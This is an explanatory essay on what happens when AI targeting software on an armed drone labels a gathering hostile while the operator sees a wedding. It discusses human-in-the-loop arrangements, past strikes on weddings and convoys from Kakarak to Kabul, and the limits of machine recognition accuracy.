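# When an armed drone labels a wedding a terrorist gathering and its operator disagrees

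## The scenario and the terms it needs

An armed drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board that carries cameras and missiles. Its crew flies it over a radio or satellite link, often from a base in another country. For most of the history of drone warfare, people alone watched the video and identified what was in it. Armed forces now also run software over the video and other sensor data. The software detects vehicles and people, tracks them as they move, and assigns them a category, or label. The label can differ from what the person at the controls believes, and then someone has to decide whether to go by the label or by the person.

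The wedding case is hypothetical, but a US drone did hit a wedding convoy in Yemen in December 2013. *Drone Case Study* (2020), from the US Army War College's peacekeeping institute (PKSOI), describes the strike.

### What the camera shows

A drone circles over a valley where an armed group operates. In the afternoon its camera shows cars and pickup trucks coming along three roads towards one walled compound. Men climb out, and perhaps a third of them carry rifles. Within an hour some forty people stand in the courtyard and more are on the way. The software has counted the vehicles, marked the rifles and matched the pattern against examples of earlier gatherings. It displays the label "terrorist gathering" on the operator's screen, with a confidence of, say, 87 per cent.

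The operator has been watching the same picture and thinks it is a wedding. Women and children have gone into a side building together, one car has cloth tied along its bonnet, nobody has posted a lookout, and men in this valley bring rifles to celebrations.

Both answers are plausible, since fighters meet in compounds and also attend family weddings. If a wanted man were among the wedding guests, both answers would be partly right. The simpler version, in which the gathering is either a wedding or a meeting of fighters, is enough to show most of the difficulties.

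Smaller scenes have the same ambiguity. In the essay *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, mentions a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window who may be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot. Ramos says soldiers infer intent from context and social cues, while software compares pixels with statistical patterns from its training. That is a fair description of where the two answers over the valley come from, but it doesn't establish which is right more often.

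### From detection to impact

A strike on this compound would be what armed forces call dynamic targeting, because nobody planned it in advance. The joint targeting doctrine of the Department of Defense (2018) divides this work into five steps (find, fix, track, target and engage), followed by an assessment. The Pentagon has since replaced that text. Citing documents that Bloomberg had seen, Amoussou (2026) reported in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the new version, approved in April 2026, makes room for more AI in choosing targets. The steps are still a useful guide to who does what, although armed forces divide the work differently and one person may hold two of the roles.

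First, the operator steers the aircraft and points the camera. This is usually the work of a crew, with one person flying and another working the sensors, but "operator" here means whoever at the controls can approve, refuse or stop the shot. The software may already influence where the camera points, since an alert about converging vehicles can lead the operator to watch one compound rather than another.

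Fixing the target means establishing exactly where it is and what it is. Armed forces use the term "positive identification" for, roughly, a reasonable certainty that the target is what the attacker takes it to be. Italy, in a note to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), placed this identification in the fix step when the targeting is dynamic. Image analysts do much of the identifying. They watch the same video as the crew, sometimes from a different base, and report what they can make out, such as the number of adult men and rifles, and possibly children. There are then three descriptions of the courtyard: the label, the analysts' report and the operator's own impression. People come and go while the crew keeps the camera on the compound, so an identification that was sound when it was made may be out of date an hour later.

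A commander decides whether to approve the strike. The commander's staff choose a weapon and estimate how many bystanders it would kill, and a legal adviser advises on whether the strike would be lawful. The commander has often watched far less of the video than the operator and depends on what others report. If they report the label "terrorist gathering" but not that the operator thinks it's a wedding, the commander may never learn that anyone disagreed.

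Once the commander clears the strike, the operator releases the missile and, with some weapons, keeps a laser on the aim point until it lands. The flight lasts seconds. Afterwards, analysts review the video to work out whom the missile killed. This may be the first time anyone finds out what the gathering was, if anyone does.

So the operator can object while the others are still identifying the target, when the clearance arrives, and perhaps for a short time after weapon release. How much an objection can affect the strike depends on how the software connects to the weapon.

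### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Suppose the drone labels the gathering in the valley and attacks it without waiting for an operator. It would then be an autonomous weapon system. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines such a system as a weapon that can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) defines lethal autonomous weapon systems in nearly the same way.

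A decision-support system filters and arranges information, forecasts what may happen or recommends an action, and a person decides whether to strike. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes two jobs these systems do, processing intelligence and nominating targets. Drawing boxes around the trucks and labelling the gathering would be processing. Putting the compound on a list of proposed strikes, perhaps with a suitable missile, would be nomination, which puts much more pressure on the operator to strike.

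If the gathering is a wedding, the label is a false positive, meaning that a civilian gathering has been labelled hostile. In an autonomous weapon, this error leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it. In a decision-support system, Blanchard and Bruun point out, the harm is indirect because a person must first accept the label and then act on it.

The two arrangements also differ in when a person decides, and about what. With an autonomous weapon, people decide beforehand and in general terms. Someone may have decided months earlier that armed men converging in vehicles count as a target, and the drone applies that rule to whatever it encounters, without anyone making a decision about this courtyard. With decision support, a person does decide about this courtyard, but the software has already sorted the information they use, which affects what they notice.

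Inspecting a drone is often not enough to tell an autonomous weapon from a decision-support system. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages it alone. Blanchard and Bruun use it to show that a system's category can depend on configuration and orders. The same is true of drones. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission by themselves under an operator's supervision. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, the operator makes the final decision on each attack. An operator can also blur the distinction through habit, since approving every recommendation without examining it turns a decision-support system,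 for practical purposes, into an autonomous weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second vocabulary describes the position of the person. The "loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that ends in a strike.

A human in the loop must approve each strike. If the operator refuses or does nothing, the drone does not fire. A commander can argue with the operator or give the job to another crew, but someone must still approve the strike.

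It can be unclear which targets an operator's approval covers. The Pentagon's nearest category, the semi-autonomous weapon, may attack a single target or a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security raises the question of whether a swarm of drones sent against a particular formation of tanks may hunt the tanks one by one if the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. The same question arises if an operator approves a strike on a gathering, but the guests leave first and four cars drive off in different directions with families inside. It is not obvious that the approval still covers the cars.

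A human on the loop supervises a strike that goes ahead unless the human stops it. The software selects the compound, the drone prepares to fire, and the operator has a limited time to call off the strike. The operator can veto a strike but cannot order one. Doing nothing now lets the strike proceed, even if the operator is only hesitating or has turned away to ask the analysts about the children. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) examines whether an operator who has very little time to use the veto controls such a weapon at all.

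A human out of the loop can neither approve nor stop the strike. The operator sent the drone to search the valley an hour ago and the radio link has since failed, or the drone never had one. In February 2025 Russia deployed a drone called the V2U, which Just Security says can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. An operator who recognised a wedding in the last frames before the link failed could not call off the strike.

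In ordinary speech, "autonomous" suggests that nobody can interfere, but the Pentagon uses the word more broadly. Its definition covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and expressly includes those an operator can override (quoted in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A drone with a human on the loop is therefore an autonomous weapon in Pentagon terms. US policy also doesn't require the stricter arrangement, a human in the loop. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) aims to correct the common belief that it does. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the underlying directive within 90 days, so the official wording may change. There is a separate debate about how much control a person ought to have, mostly under the name of meaningful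 human control.

### Four combinations of label and reading

The software can label the gathering hostile or civilian, and the operator can take it for an enemy meeting or for a wedding.

| | Operator sees an enemy meeting | Operator sees a wedding |
|---|---|---|
| **Label: hostile** | Both favour a strike. If both are wrong, guests die and no disagreement has given warning. | The scenario. Going by the label may kill guests; going by the operator may let fighters leave. |
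| **Label: civilian** | The reverse case. Going by the operator may kill guests; going by the label may let fighters leave. | Both favour holding fire. If both are wrong, fighters leave. |

Agreement may be more reassuring than it should be. Ramos recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion. Ramos authorised fire, it went to the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. An operator and software that depend on the same camera can make the same mistake just as easily.

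The two disagreements endanger people in different ways. Suppose the gathering is in fact a wedding. If the software labels it hostile and the operator correctly disagrees, the danger is that the operator will defer to the software and guests will die. If the software labels it civilian and the operator sees an enemy, the danger is that the operator will override the correct label. A general remedy is hard to find because anything that makes operators readier to override the software protects guests it has labelled hostile but endangers those it has labelled civilian.

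In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) propose software for the reverse case. It looks only for what an attacker must not hit, such as a red cross on a tent or a person surrendering. They describe it as a safety net that takes nothing away from what a careful human would do and offers a chance to correct a human mistake. They concede that the software will sometimes mark a legitimate target as protected, and the attacker will wrongly call off a strike. This error is a false negative, in which a hostile gathering is labelled civilian. They expect it to be infrequent unless an enemy learns to provoke it, for instance by faking the signs of protection.

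The reverse case, in which the software finds civilians and the operator sees an enemy, also requires the operator to have a different power. An operator with only a veto can stop a strike on a wedding labeled hostile, but cannot order one on a wedding labeled civilian. The reverse disagreement becomes dangerous to guests when a person can order a strike despite the label.

### Can, will and should

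Three questions about the operator are easy to confuse. Whether the operator *can* intervene depends on the controls, the radio link, the time available and the operator's authority. Whether the operator *will* intervene depends on psychology and the surrounding organisation, since a person with a working abort button may still trust the label over the evidence on the screen. Whether the operator or the drone *should* prevail depends on how often each is right, how much harm each kind of error does, and what the law requires of an attacker in doubt.

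Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Someone who would certainly stop the strike if they could may have no way to do so, and an operator who does stop it may have mistaken a meeting of fighters for a wedding.

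## What observers saw and missed in past strikes on gatherings

Since 2001 armed forces have repeatedly attacked weddings, funerals and religious gatherings, in most cases believing that they were attacking fighters. Official inquiries, UN investigators and human rights groups have reconstructed some of these strikes in enough detail to establish what the observers could see and how they interpreted it. No public evidence shows that software labelled the people as fighters in any of them. People did that, using video and intelligence reports, so the strikes are not evidence of how often software errs or how operators behave when it contradicts them. They do show what a wedding looks like from several kilometres up. In some of these strikes, observers also contradicted each other before the attack, which is the nearest real counterpart to an operator who disagrees with a label.

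### Gunfire over Kakarak

On 1 July 2002 an AC-130, a crewed American gunship, was circling over the village of Kakarak in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. US forces were searching the area for Taliban leaders and believed that their head, Mullah Omar, was hiding there. The crew saw gunfire from the ground. Wedding guests were shooting into the air, as Pashtun guests often do, but the Americans took it for anti-aircraft fire and attacked. Counts of the dead range from about 30 to 54. That September the US military closed its investigation and found no wrongdoing.

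The crew were right that there was gunfire but mistook its purpose at a time when they thought someone was trying to shoot them down. A drone crew does not face that danger, so it can usually watch for longer, although having troops on the ground nearby can still make the decision urgent.

Six years later American aircraft bombed a party that was walking a bride to her groom's village in Haska Meyna district, in eastern Afghanistan. The US military first described the dead as militants. Afghan government investigators counted 47 dead civilians, including the bride, and said 39 were women and children.

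### The convoy near Radda

The Yemeni strike of December 2013 involved a drone, a long approval process and a named target. The two families had eaten lunch at the home of the bride's parents and were escorting the couple along a mountain road to a second celebration. Human Rights Watch's *A Wedding That Became a Funeral* (2014), based on interviews with relatives, officials and journalists, reports that 50 to 60 people, nearly all of them grown men, were travelling in eleven vehicles. Alkarama, another human rights group, sent a delegation within a week and counted 14 cars. One Yemeni official said many of the men carried military rifles. The convoy stopped to wait for a car with a flat tyre. At about half past four the drone fired four Hellfire missiles. One hit a pickup truck just after three or four men had jumped out of it and run, and the others landed close by. The missiles killed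 at least 12 men and wounded at least 15 people.

Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the US military command that carried out the strike, was targeting Shawqi al-Badani, a member of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch whom US officials linked to a plot against American embassies. Zenko's *You Might Have Missed* quotes a CNN story in which two Yemeni security officials said intelligence reports had identified the vehicles as carrying militants. If the officials were right, the convoy had been labeled militant before the strike, and the rifles and the absence of women would have seemed to confirm that label.

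The Star Tribune's *Who should control drones?* (2014) reports, citing two unnamed US officials, that the CIA warned JSOC before the attack that it lacked confidence in the intelligence. JSOC could have stopped the strike but went ahead. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* describes a May 2013 Pentagon slide setting out the chain of command for approving such operations, but nobody has said publicly who in that chain heard of the CIA's warning.

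The agencies reviewed the evidence again after the strike and still disagreed. According to the Star Tribune, the analysts all had access to the aerial video, intercepted communications and tips from Yemenis. JSOC insisted that everyone it had hit was a militant. CIA analysts thought some of the victims might be villagers, and the National Counterterrorism Center, which coordinates intelligence from several agencies, considered the evidence inconclusive. A congressional aide whom the military had briefed said, "This was not a wedding," but Human Rights Watch found that it was.

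The identities of the dead are less clear. Relatives said all of them were civilians from two local families, and that nobody in the convoy knew al-Badani. But some witnesses told the journalist Iona Craig that another wanted man, Nasr al-Hotami, had been in the pickup and escaped. Human Rights Watch concluded that some, if not all, of the dead and wounded were civilians and that members of al-Qaeda may have been travelling with them. Its researchers could not visit the site for security reasons.

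A Yemeni security analyst, Abd al-Salam Muhammad, gave Human Rights Watch three reasons to think all 12 dead were civilians. Provincial officials had apologised and given the families about $159,000 and 101 Kalashnikovs, a tribal gesture of apology. Al-Qaeda, which often claims its dead as martyrs, had not claimed any of these. And the families of known al-Qaeda members would not have displayed the bodies in the provincial capital. The payment is perhaps weaker evidence than it looks, because armed protesters had been blocking the main road to Sanaa and the governor needed it open. The other two reasons are harder to dismiss. PBS's *U.S. drone strike may have killed up to a dozen civilians* (2014) reported that the US held two investigations but officials refused to publish the details.

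### Forty men near Bounti

The fullest account of a wedding under surveillance comes from Mali. On 3 January 2021 a French Reaper drone detected two people on a motorcycle near the village of Bounti and tracked them to an isolated spot, where they joined about forty grown men. The French general staff later said it had formally identified the men as an armed terrorist group from their behaviour, their equipment and other intelligence. At three in the afternoon, after about ninety minutes of observation, two Mirage fighter jets bombed them. France had reason to expect an enemy in the area, because bombs had killed five French soldiers within 100 kilometres of Bounti in the preceding days (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

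The UN mission in Mali, MINUSMA, sent fifteen human rights officers and two forensic experts, who interviewed at least 115 people individually and about 200 in groups. MINUSMA's *Rapport sur l’incident de Bounty du 3 janvier 2021* (2021) concluded that about a hundred people had gathered to celebrate a wedding, after a religious ceremony in the bride's village the evening before. The groom's relatives had chosen a lightly wooded place a kilometre from the village because it suited so many guests better. People did not usually hold weddings there. The women and small children were cooking the meal at some farm hamlets, also about a kilometre away. The men and adolescent boys sat in seven groups, by age and friendship, a few dozen metres apart. There was no music, dancing or other visible sign of celebration.

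Five armed men, presumably from an Islamist group called Katiba Serma, had also arrived that morning on three motorcycles, and at least one carried his weapon openly. Two left before the bombs fell. The strike killed the other three and 19 civilians, three of whom died on the way to medical care. All the dead were men, aged 23 to 71.

Much of what the French reported was accurate. The group consisted of grown men with motorcycles in an isolated spot, and no women or children were with them. A drone crew over Bounti had neither of the clues available to the operator in the hypothetical valley, cloth on a car bonnet and children going into a side building. The remaining clues took longer to observe. Guests walked back and forth to houses ten minutes away, some of the men were old, and the group had been sitting there since nine in the morning. MINUSMA doubted that ninety minutes of observation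 was enough to establish that everyone present belonged to an armed group. It is not known whether anyone in the French chain of command shared that doubt.

France rejected the findings. The defence ministry's press release, *Réaction au rapport de la Minusma sur les frappes de janvier* (2021), complains that the UN relied on anonymous local witnesses who might have sympathised with the jihadists or feared them. It points out that some had described a helicopter, although no French or Malian helicopter was operating in the area that day. When Bellingcat published *France Targeted ‘Terrorists’ with a US-Made Bomb in Mali* (2022), the defence minister's most recent position was still that the dead were terrorists.

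Outsiders can't check the testimony, as the ministry says, but they can't check France's identification either, because France never gave MINUSMA the intelligence behind it. The UN's account is more credible because its inquiry established that the five armed men were there, which a village covering up for fighters would have tried to hide. The UN experts found no weapons, ammunition or burnt motorcycles, but this is limited evidence because they arrived 22 days after the strike, and the Malian defence ministry said men in pickups and on motorcycles had come for the dead and wounded soon after it.

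### What a wedding shares with an armed gathering

In both Yemen and Mali, custom kept women out of sight or left very few among the men. Human Rights Watch explains that Yemeni weddings separate the sexes, including on the bride's journey to her new home, and that men in tribal areas commonly travel with assault rifles and fire them to celebrate. A wedding procession can therefore look a lot like a militia on the move.

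| What an observer sees | Why it happens at a wedding | Where it preceded a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Gunfire into the air | Guests are celebrating | Kakarak, 2002 |
| Many vehicles travelling together | The families are escorting the bride | Radda, 2013 |
| Men with rifles | Men in the area carry them routinely | Radda, 2013 |
| Almost no women or children | The sexes celebrate or travel apart | Radda, 2013; Bounti, 2021 |
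| Men gathered away from houses | The guests need shade and space | Bounti, 2021 |
| Armed men joining the group | Fighters have come to the wedding | Bounti, 2021 |

In the last row, the most awkward case, the observer was right about the armed men but misjudged nearly everyone else. One of MINUSMA's sources blamed the disaster entirely on the guest whose weapon was visible.

Other peaceful gatherings have similar features. Emmerson's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2014) reviewed 37 drone strikes for the UN Human Rights Council. In one, in March 2011, tribal elders in North Waziristan, Pakistan, were sitting in two circles to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. Missiles hit both circles and killed about 43 people, most of them civilians. The elders had told the local authorities about the meeting in advance, but the video did not show why they were sitting in circles. In December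 2023, a Nigerian army drone attacked villagers at a Muslim festival in Tudun Biri, Kaduna State, killing at least 85. The military later said it had mistaken their pattern of activity for that of bandits.

All of these features have some value as evidence, since armed groups do travel in convoys and carry rifles. How much suspicion they should raise depends on how many harmless gatherings in the same area also have them.

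### When nobody agrees on what the gathering was

It would be useful to judge whether each observer of these strikes was right. This is fairly easy for Kakarak but harder for Radda, where JSOC would consider its own judgment correct and Human Rights Watch would not. An observer at Radda who said "this is a wedding" would have been right about the occasion but might have been wrong to conclude that no wanted man was there. The CIA's position before the strike was only that the intelligence was weak, which could be a sound judgment regardless of who was in the cars.

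Some gatherings included both militants and civilians. Emmerson reports that missiles struck the funeral of a Taliban commander in South Waziristan in June 2009 and killed up to 83 people. Active Taliban members were among the mourners, and estimates of the civilian dead range from 18 to 50. Labeling the whole gathering either "hostile" or "civilian" would have been wrong for many of the people there.

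The first official account of a strike is also a poor guide to who died. After a strike on a vehicle in Kunar province, Afghanistan, in September 2013, the NATO-led force denied that civilians could have died. It confirmed the deaths of a woman and a child only when the UN pressed it to look again. An armed force that assesses its own strikes soon afterward will record some false positives as successes, and software trained on those records would learn to repeat the errors.

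The cases that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Investigators come after people have been killed and have no reason to visit a wedding that somebody recognised in time, so there are no comparable files on operators whose doubts stopped a strike. The known strikes can show how recognition fails, but they are not a sound basis for estimating how often it fails.

### Children in the convoy, Uruzgan 2010

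One case is well documented because the US military published much of its investigation, which Emmerson treats as the standard for other states. It is also the clearest example of observers disagreeing while there was still time to act on the disagreement.

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, three vehicles carrying more than 30 people were driving through Uruzgan. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the first part of a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory, some men hoped to find work in Iran, students were returning to university, shopkeepers were going to buy stock, and families had medical appointments or relatives to visit. A few hours earlier, about a dozen American special forces soldiers had landed near the village of Khod, and a Predator drone was watching the roads around them.

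At 6:15 the vehicles stopped three and a half miles from the soldiers. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* says the Predator's pilot, in Nevada, reported 18 people getting out and "spreading out". The crew recognised that they had stopped to pray, and in the transcript they treat the prayer as another sign that these were Taliban.

Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, were watching the same video and reported children. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes how one analyst watched the screen, another typed up conclusions, and the screeners sent them by internet chat to an intelligence coordinator in Nevada. The Predator crew then had to radio them to an air controller who was with the soldiers and advised the captain in command. The crew didn't believe the report of children and complained that the screeners were quicker to identify a child than a rifle. As the report was passed on, "children"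 became "adolescents", who were then counted as military-aged males.

By the time helicopters arrived to attack, the convoy had turned away from Khod. The captain read this as an enemy force manoeuvring, according to an account reposted in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015). The same account says the helicopter crews heard only that they were clear to engage 21 military-aged males with at least three weapons. Nobody mentioned adolescents or children to them. The crews stopped firing when they noticed women. The US estimated 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including boys aged three and four.

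Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. He also blamed higher command posts for failing to give the captain evidence and analysis that should have changed his assessment, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*. Accounts differ on how much the captain knew. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports that both the pilot and the captain disregarded the analysts' warnings, which implies that some version of them reached him. The Army concluded that there was no urgent need to attack the vehicles, according to an article reposted by Aussie Observer (2011).

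Adding observers did not help, because it could not widen the camera's narrow field of view. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Gregory writes that the commander in Florida doubled the number of people at every position as the number of vehicles grew. Gregory describes an "interpretive momentum" that built up between the Predator crew and the air controller. Once they had settled on "Taliban", they interpreted each new ambiguous detail to fit. The screeners were outside that conversation, which may be why they were the ones who saw children. They had no power to stop the helicopters and could only type their doubts into the chat.

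### A white car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021 the crew of an American Reaper fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota in a residential courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and the US military expected another attack. It had followed the car by drone for about eight hours and watched the driver and other men load containers, which observers took for explosives. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an employee of an American aid organisation, and the containers very probably held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting it was a mistake.

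Ninety minutes of watching was arguably too short at Bounti, but here eight hours made matters worse, because the observers took every errand as part of a bomber's preparations for an attack. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the error largely to confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. A child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, although Said thought an observer in the middle of the operation could easily have missed the child. According to press reports, the CIA sent a warning about civilians, possibly including children, only seconds before impact.

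Gonzalez, a former drone crew member, told Coffee or Die Magazine that he could hardly believe the Kabul strike, given how many people watch every strike. Many people also watched the 2010 convoy. Extra observers help most when they form their own view, but most of those in Kabul were looking for a bomber because someone had told them to expect one.

### Iran Air 655 and what the Aegis system knew

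The best-known example of the reverse case, in which the human sees an enemy, predates armed drones. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military and civilian flights shared. The ship shot it down about seven minutes later. The aircraft was Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on its scheduled route to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

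The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not support the common claim that Aegis, the ship's computerised combat system, had correctly identified the airliner and was overruled by the crew. Aegis tracked aircraft and recorded their position, speed, altitude and transponder signals (coded radio replies to a query), but it could not tell what type of aircraft they were, and no display labelled this one an airliner. Classification depended on procedure and human judgment. An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas started out as "unknown, assumed enemy", and the crew then decided that this one was an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew from the same airfield.

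The system's data did contradict that decision. The ship's tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor, at ordinary airliner speed and with a transponder code of the kind civilian flights use. At the moment of launch it was above 12,000 feet and still rising, while crew members were reporting that it had dropped below 8,000 feet and was descending towards the ship. Others had reported a military transponder code. Fogarty's team thought the operator had probably left the device that reads these codes pointed at the airfield, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The team had no technical explanation for the mistaken reports of a descent, and suggested that the men, under stress and already expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data. Later analysts have proposed that the system had reassigned the airliner's original track number to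 another aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked for the old number got data on that aircraft instead.

The display made it easier to believe wrongly that the aircraft was descending. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. A careful reading of the data would have shown that the aircraft was not descending, and the supposed descent was a large part of what made it look like an attacker. It would not have proved that the aircraft was civilian, since military aircraft can use the same type of transponder code.

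Iran Air 655 is only partly a reverse case. The crew of the Vincennes had no civilian label to override. They acted on a false account of correct data, and the explicit disagreement came from people. An officer in the ship's command centre called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, Captain David Carlson had followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He wrote the next year that he had not thought to push for a re-evaluation.

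## What the machine's label tells the operator

The crew of the Vincennes drew the wrong conclusion from correct data, whereas the drone operator sees the machine's conclusion, "terrorist gathering", and perhaps very little of the data behind it. How seriously to take the label depends on what went into it and on what share of the valley's gatherings are hostile, which no camera can show.

### From pixels to a label

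To a computer, a video frame is a grid of numbers. A detector, a neural network trained on many labelled pictures, draws boxes around objects in the frame and gives each box a category, such as "truck" or "person", and a score between 0 and 1. A second program, the tracker, links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that a truck filmed at noon and again at one o'clock counts as one truck with a route.

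Other software adds data that a camera can't supply. Phone networks record roughly where each phone is, and an armed force with those records can look up which phones are in the compound and where they were last week. The Pentagon's main targeting platform, Maven Smart System, combines sources like these. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. In the 2026 war with Iran, the sources included radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

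The last step turns all of this into the label "terrorist gathering". The software may apply a rule that somebody wrote (armed men, several vehicles, a phone that a suspect once used), or it may compare the scene with earlier gatherings that analysts marked as hostile. A language model could also help. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, has said that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time.

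A mistake at one step carries over into the next. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a case from Gaza in which a language model translated an Arabic word for something like "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody caught that error. Even when each step is fairly reliable, the whole chain can be much less so. If a label depends on four independent steps, each right nine times in ten, all four are right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴).

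### Recognition and purpose

The label "terrorist gathering" is an inference about why people have come together. Anyone with a sharper picture can check whether the machine has correctly recognized a rifle, but a sharper picture may not help at all in judging the purpose of the gathering, since wedding guests may carry rifles too.

In 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that the attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Either way, the software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat told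 the truth, people were wrong about what it was doing there.

Better recognition would prevent some mistakes. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes a member of the Maven team who wrote, after the 2021 Kabul strike, that the ten victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Perhaps a detector would have found the child who was visible two minutes before launch. It would also have found men loading containers into a white car, but the observers had already seen that and were wrong about what the containers held.

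### Signature strikes and pattern of life

People were inferring purpose from behaviour long before software did. A signature strike is an attack on people whose identities the attacker doesn't know but whose behaviour fits a profile, the "signature". According to *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?*, the attacker observes this behaviour over several days. The observations produce a pattern of life, a record of people's movements and habits, such as where a man sleeps, whom he visits and when he goes to market.

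US officials defended such strikes by citing the length of the surveillance. ProPublica collected their statements, including one from 2010 that the CIA struck people whose "actions over time" had made the threat obvious. Officials rarely discussed the method itself. When asked about signature strikes, John Brennan, then the White House counterterrorism adviser, replied that he had been talking about strikes on specific individuals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

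Shabibi lists pattern-of-life analysis among Maven's tasks. It suits a person better than a wedding because it relies on repeated behavior, such as a courier's route, and a wedding happens only once. Three weeks of tracking may establish a lot about one guest's truck but almost nothing about why forty people came today.

Profiles also have a statistical weakness. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses surveillance that flags anyone who matches enough attributes on a list. Requiring more matches cuts false alarms very quickly if innocent people match only by chance, although beyond a certain point it also misses real targets. In the valley, a wedding procession customarily includes rifles, a convoy and a group of men without women, so these matches occur together and the third adds much less evidence than it appears to.

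### How often recognition succeeds

The newest published figures on military recognition are very good when the surroundings are familiar and very poor when they are not. The standard radar test, MSTAR, uses images of ten types of military vehicle, and good networks now name the right type about 99 per cent of the time. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) examined what the networks were relying on. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and a network trained on the remaining border of bare ground still named the right type 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

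Shaya then used a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network scored 97 per cent in the kinds of scene it had trained on and 23 per cent in new ones. When it could use only the vehicle, its score in the new scenes rose to 31 per cent, so the background had been reducing its accuracy there. Accuracy also depended on the radar's downward angle, averaging 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away.

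*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors trained on civilian pictures, using new footage from ordinary cameras at European military sites. The best reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent. This measure combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, so it is not the share of vehicles and people found. It also accepts a box only if the box fits the object closely enough, so a detector could lose credit for leaving out a tank's gun barrel. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector reached 10 per cent for small objects viewed from the air, which are mostly what a drone crew looks at. Armed forces train on their own footage and ought to do better than this, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still essential.

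Maven's early record fits the same pattern. Kraus, reviewing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that more than half of the software's detections were wrong after it first went to Somalia at the end of 2017, although during one raid it picked out a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, says models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Those models are years old, but unfamiliar backgrounds evidently still cause trouble, given Shaya's results from November 2026.

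All these figures are for objects. Liezenga and colleagues had to merge tanks, trucks and cars into one category, "vehicle". They note that a person would still have to judge the threat. A high score on vehicles is therefore a poor guide to how often the label "terrorist gathering" is right.

### What a score of 95 per cent means

If the screen shows the label with a confidence of 95 per cent, that number is the model's score for the label. An operator could easily mistake it for a 95 per cent chance that the gathering is hostile.

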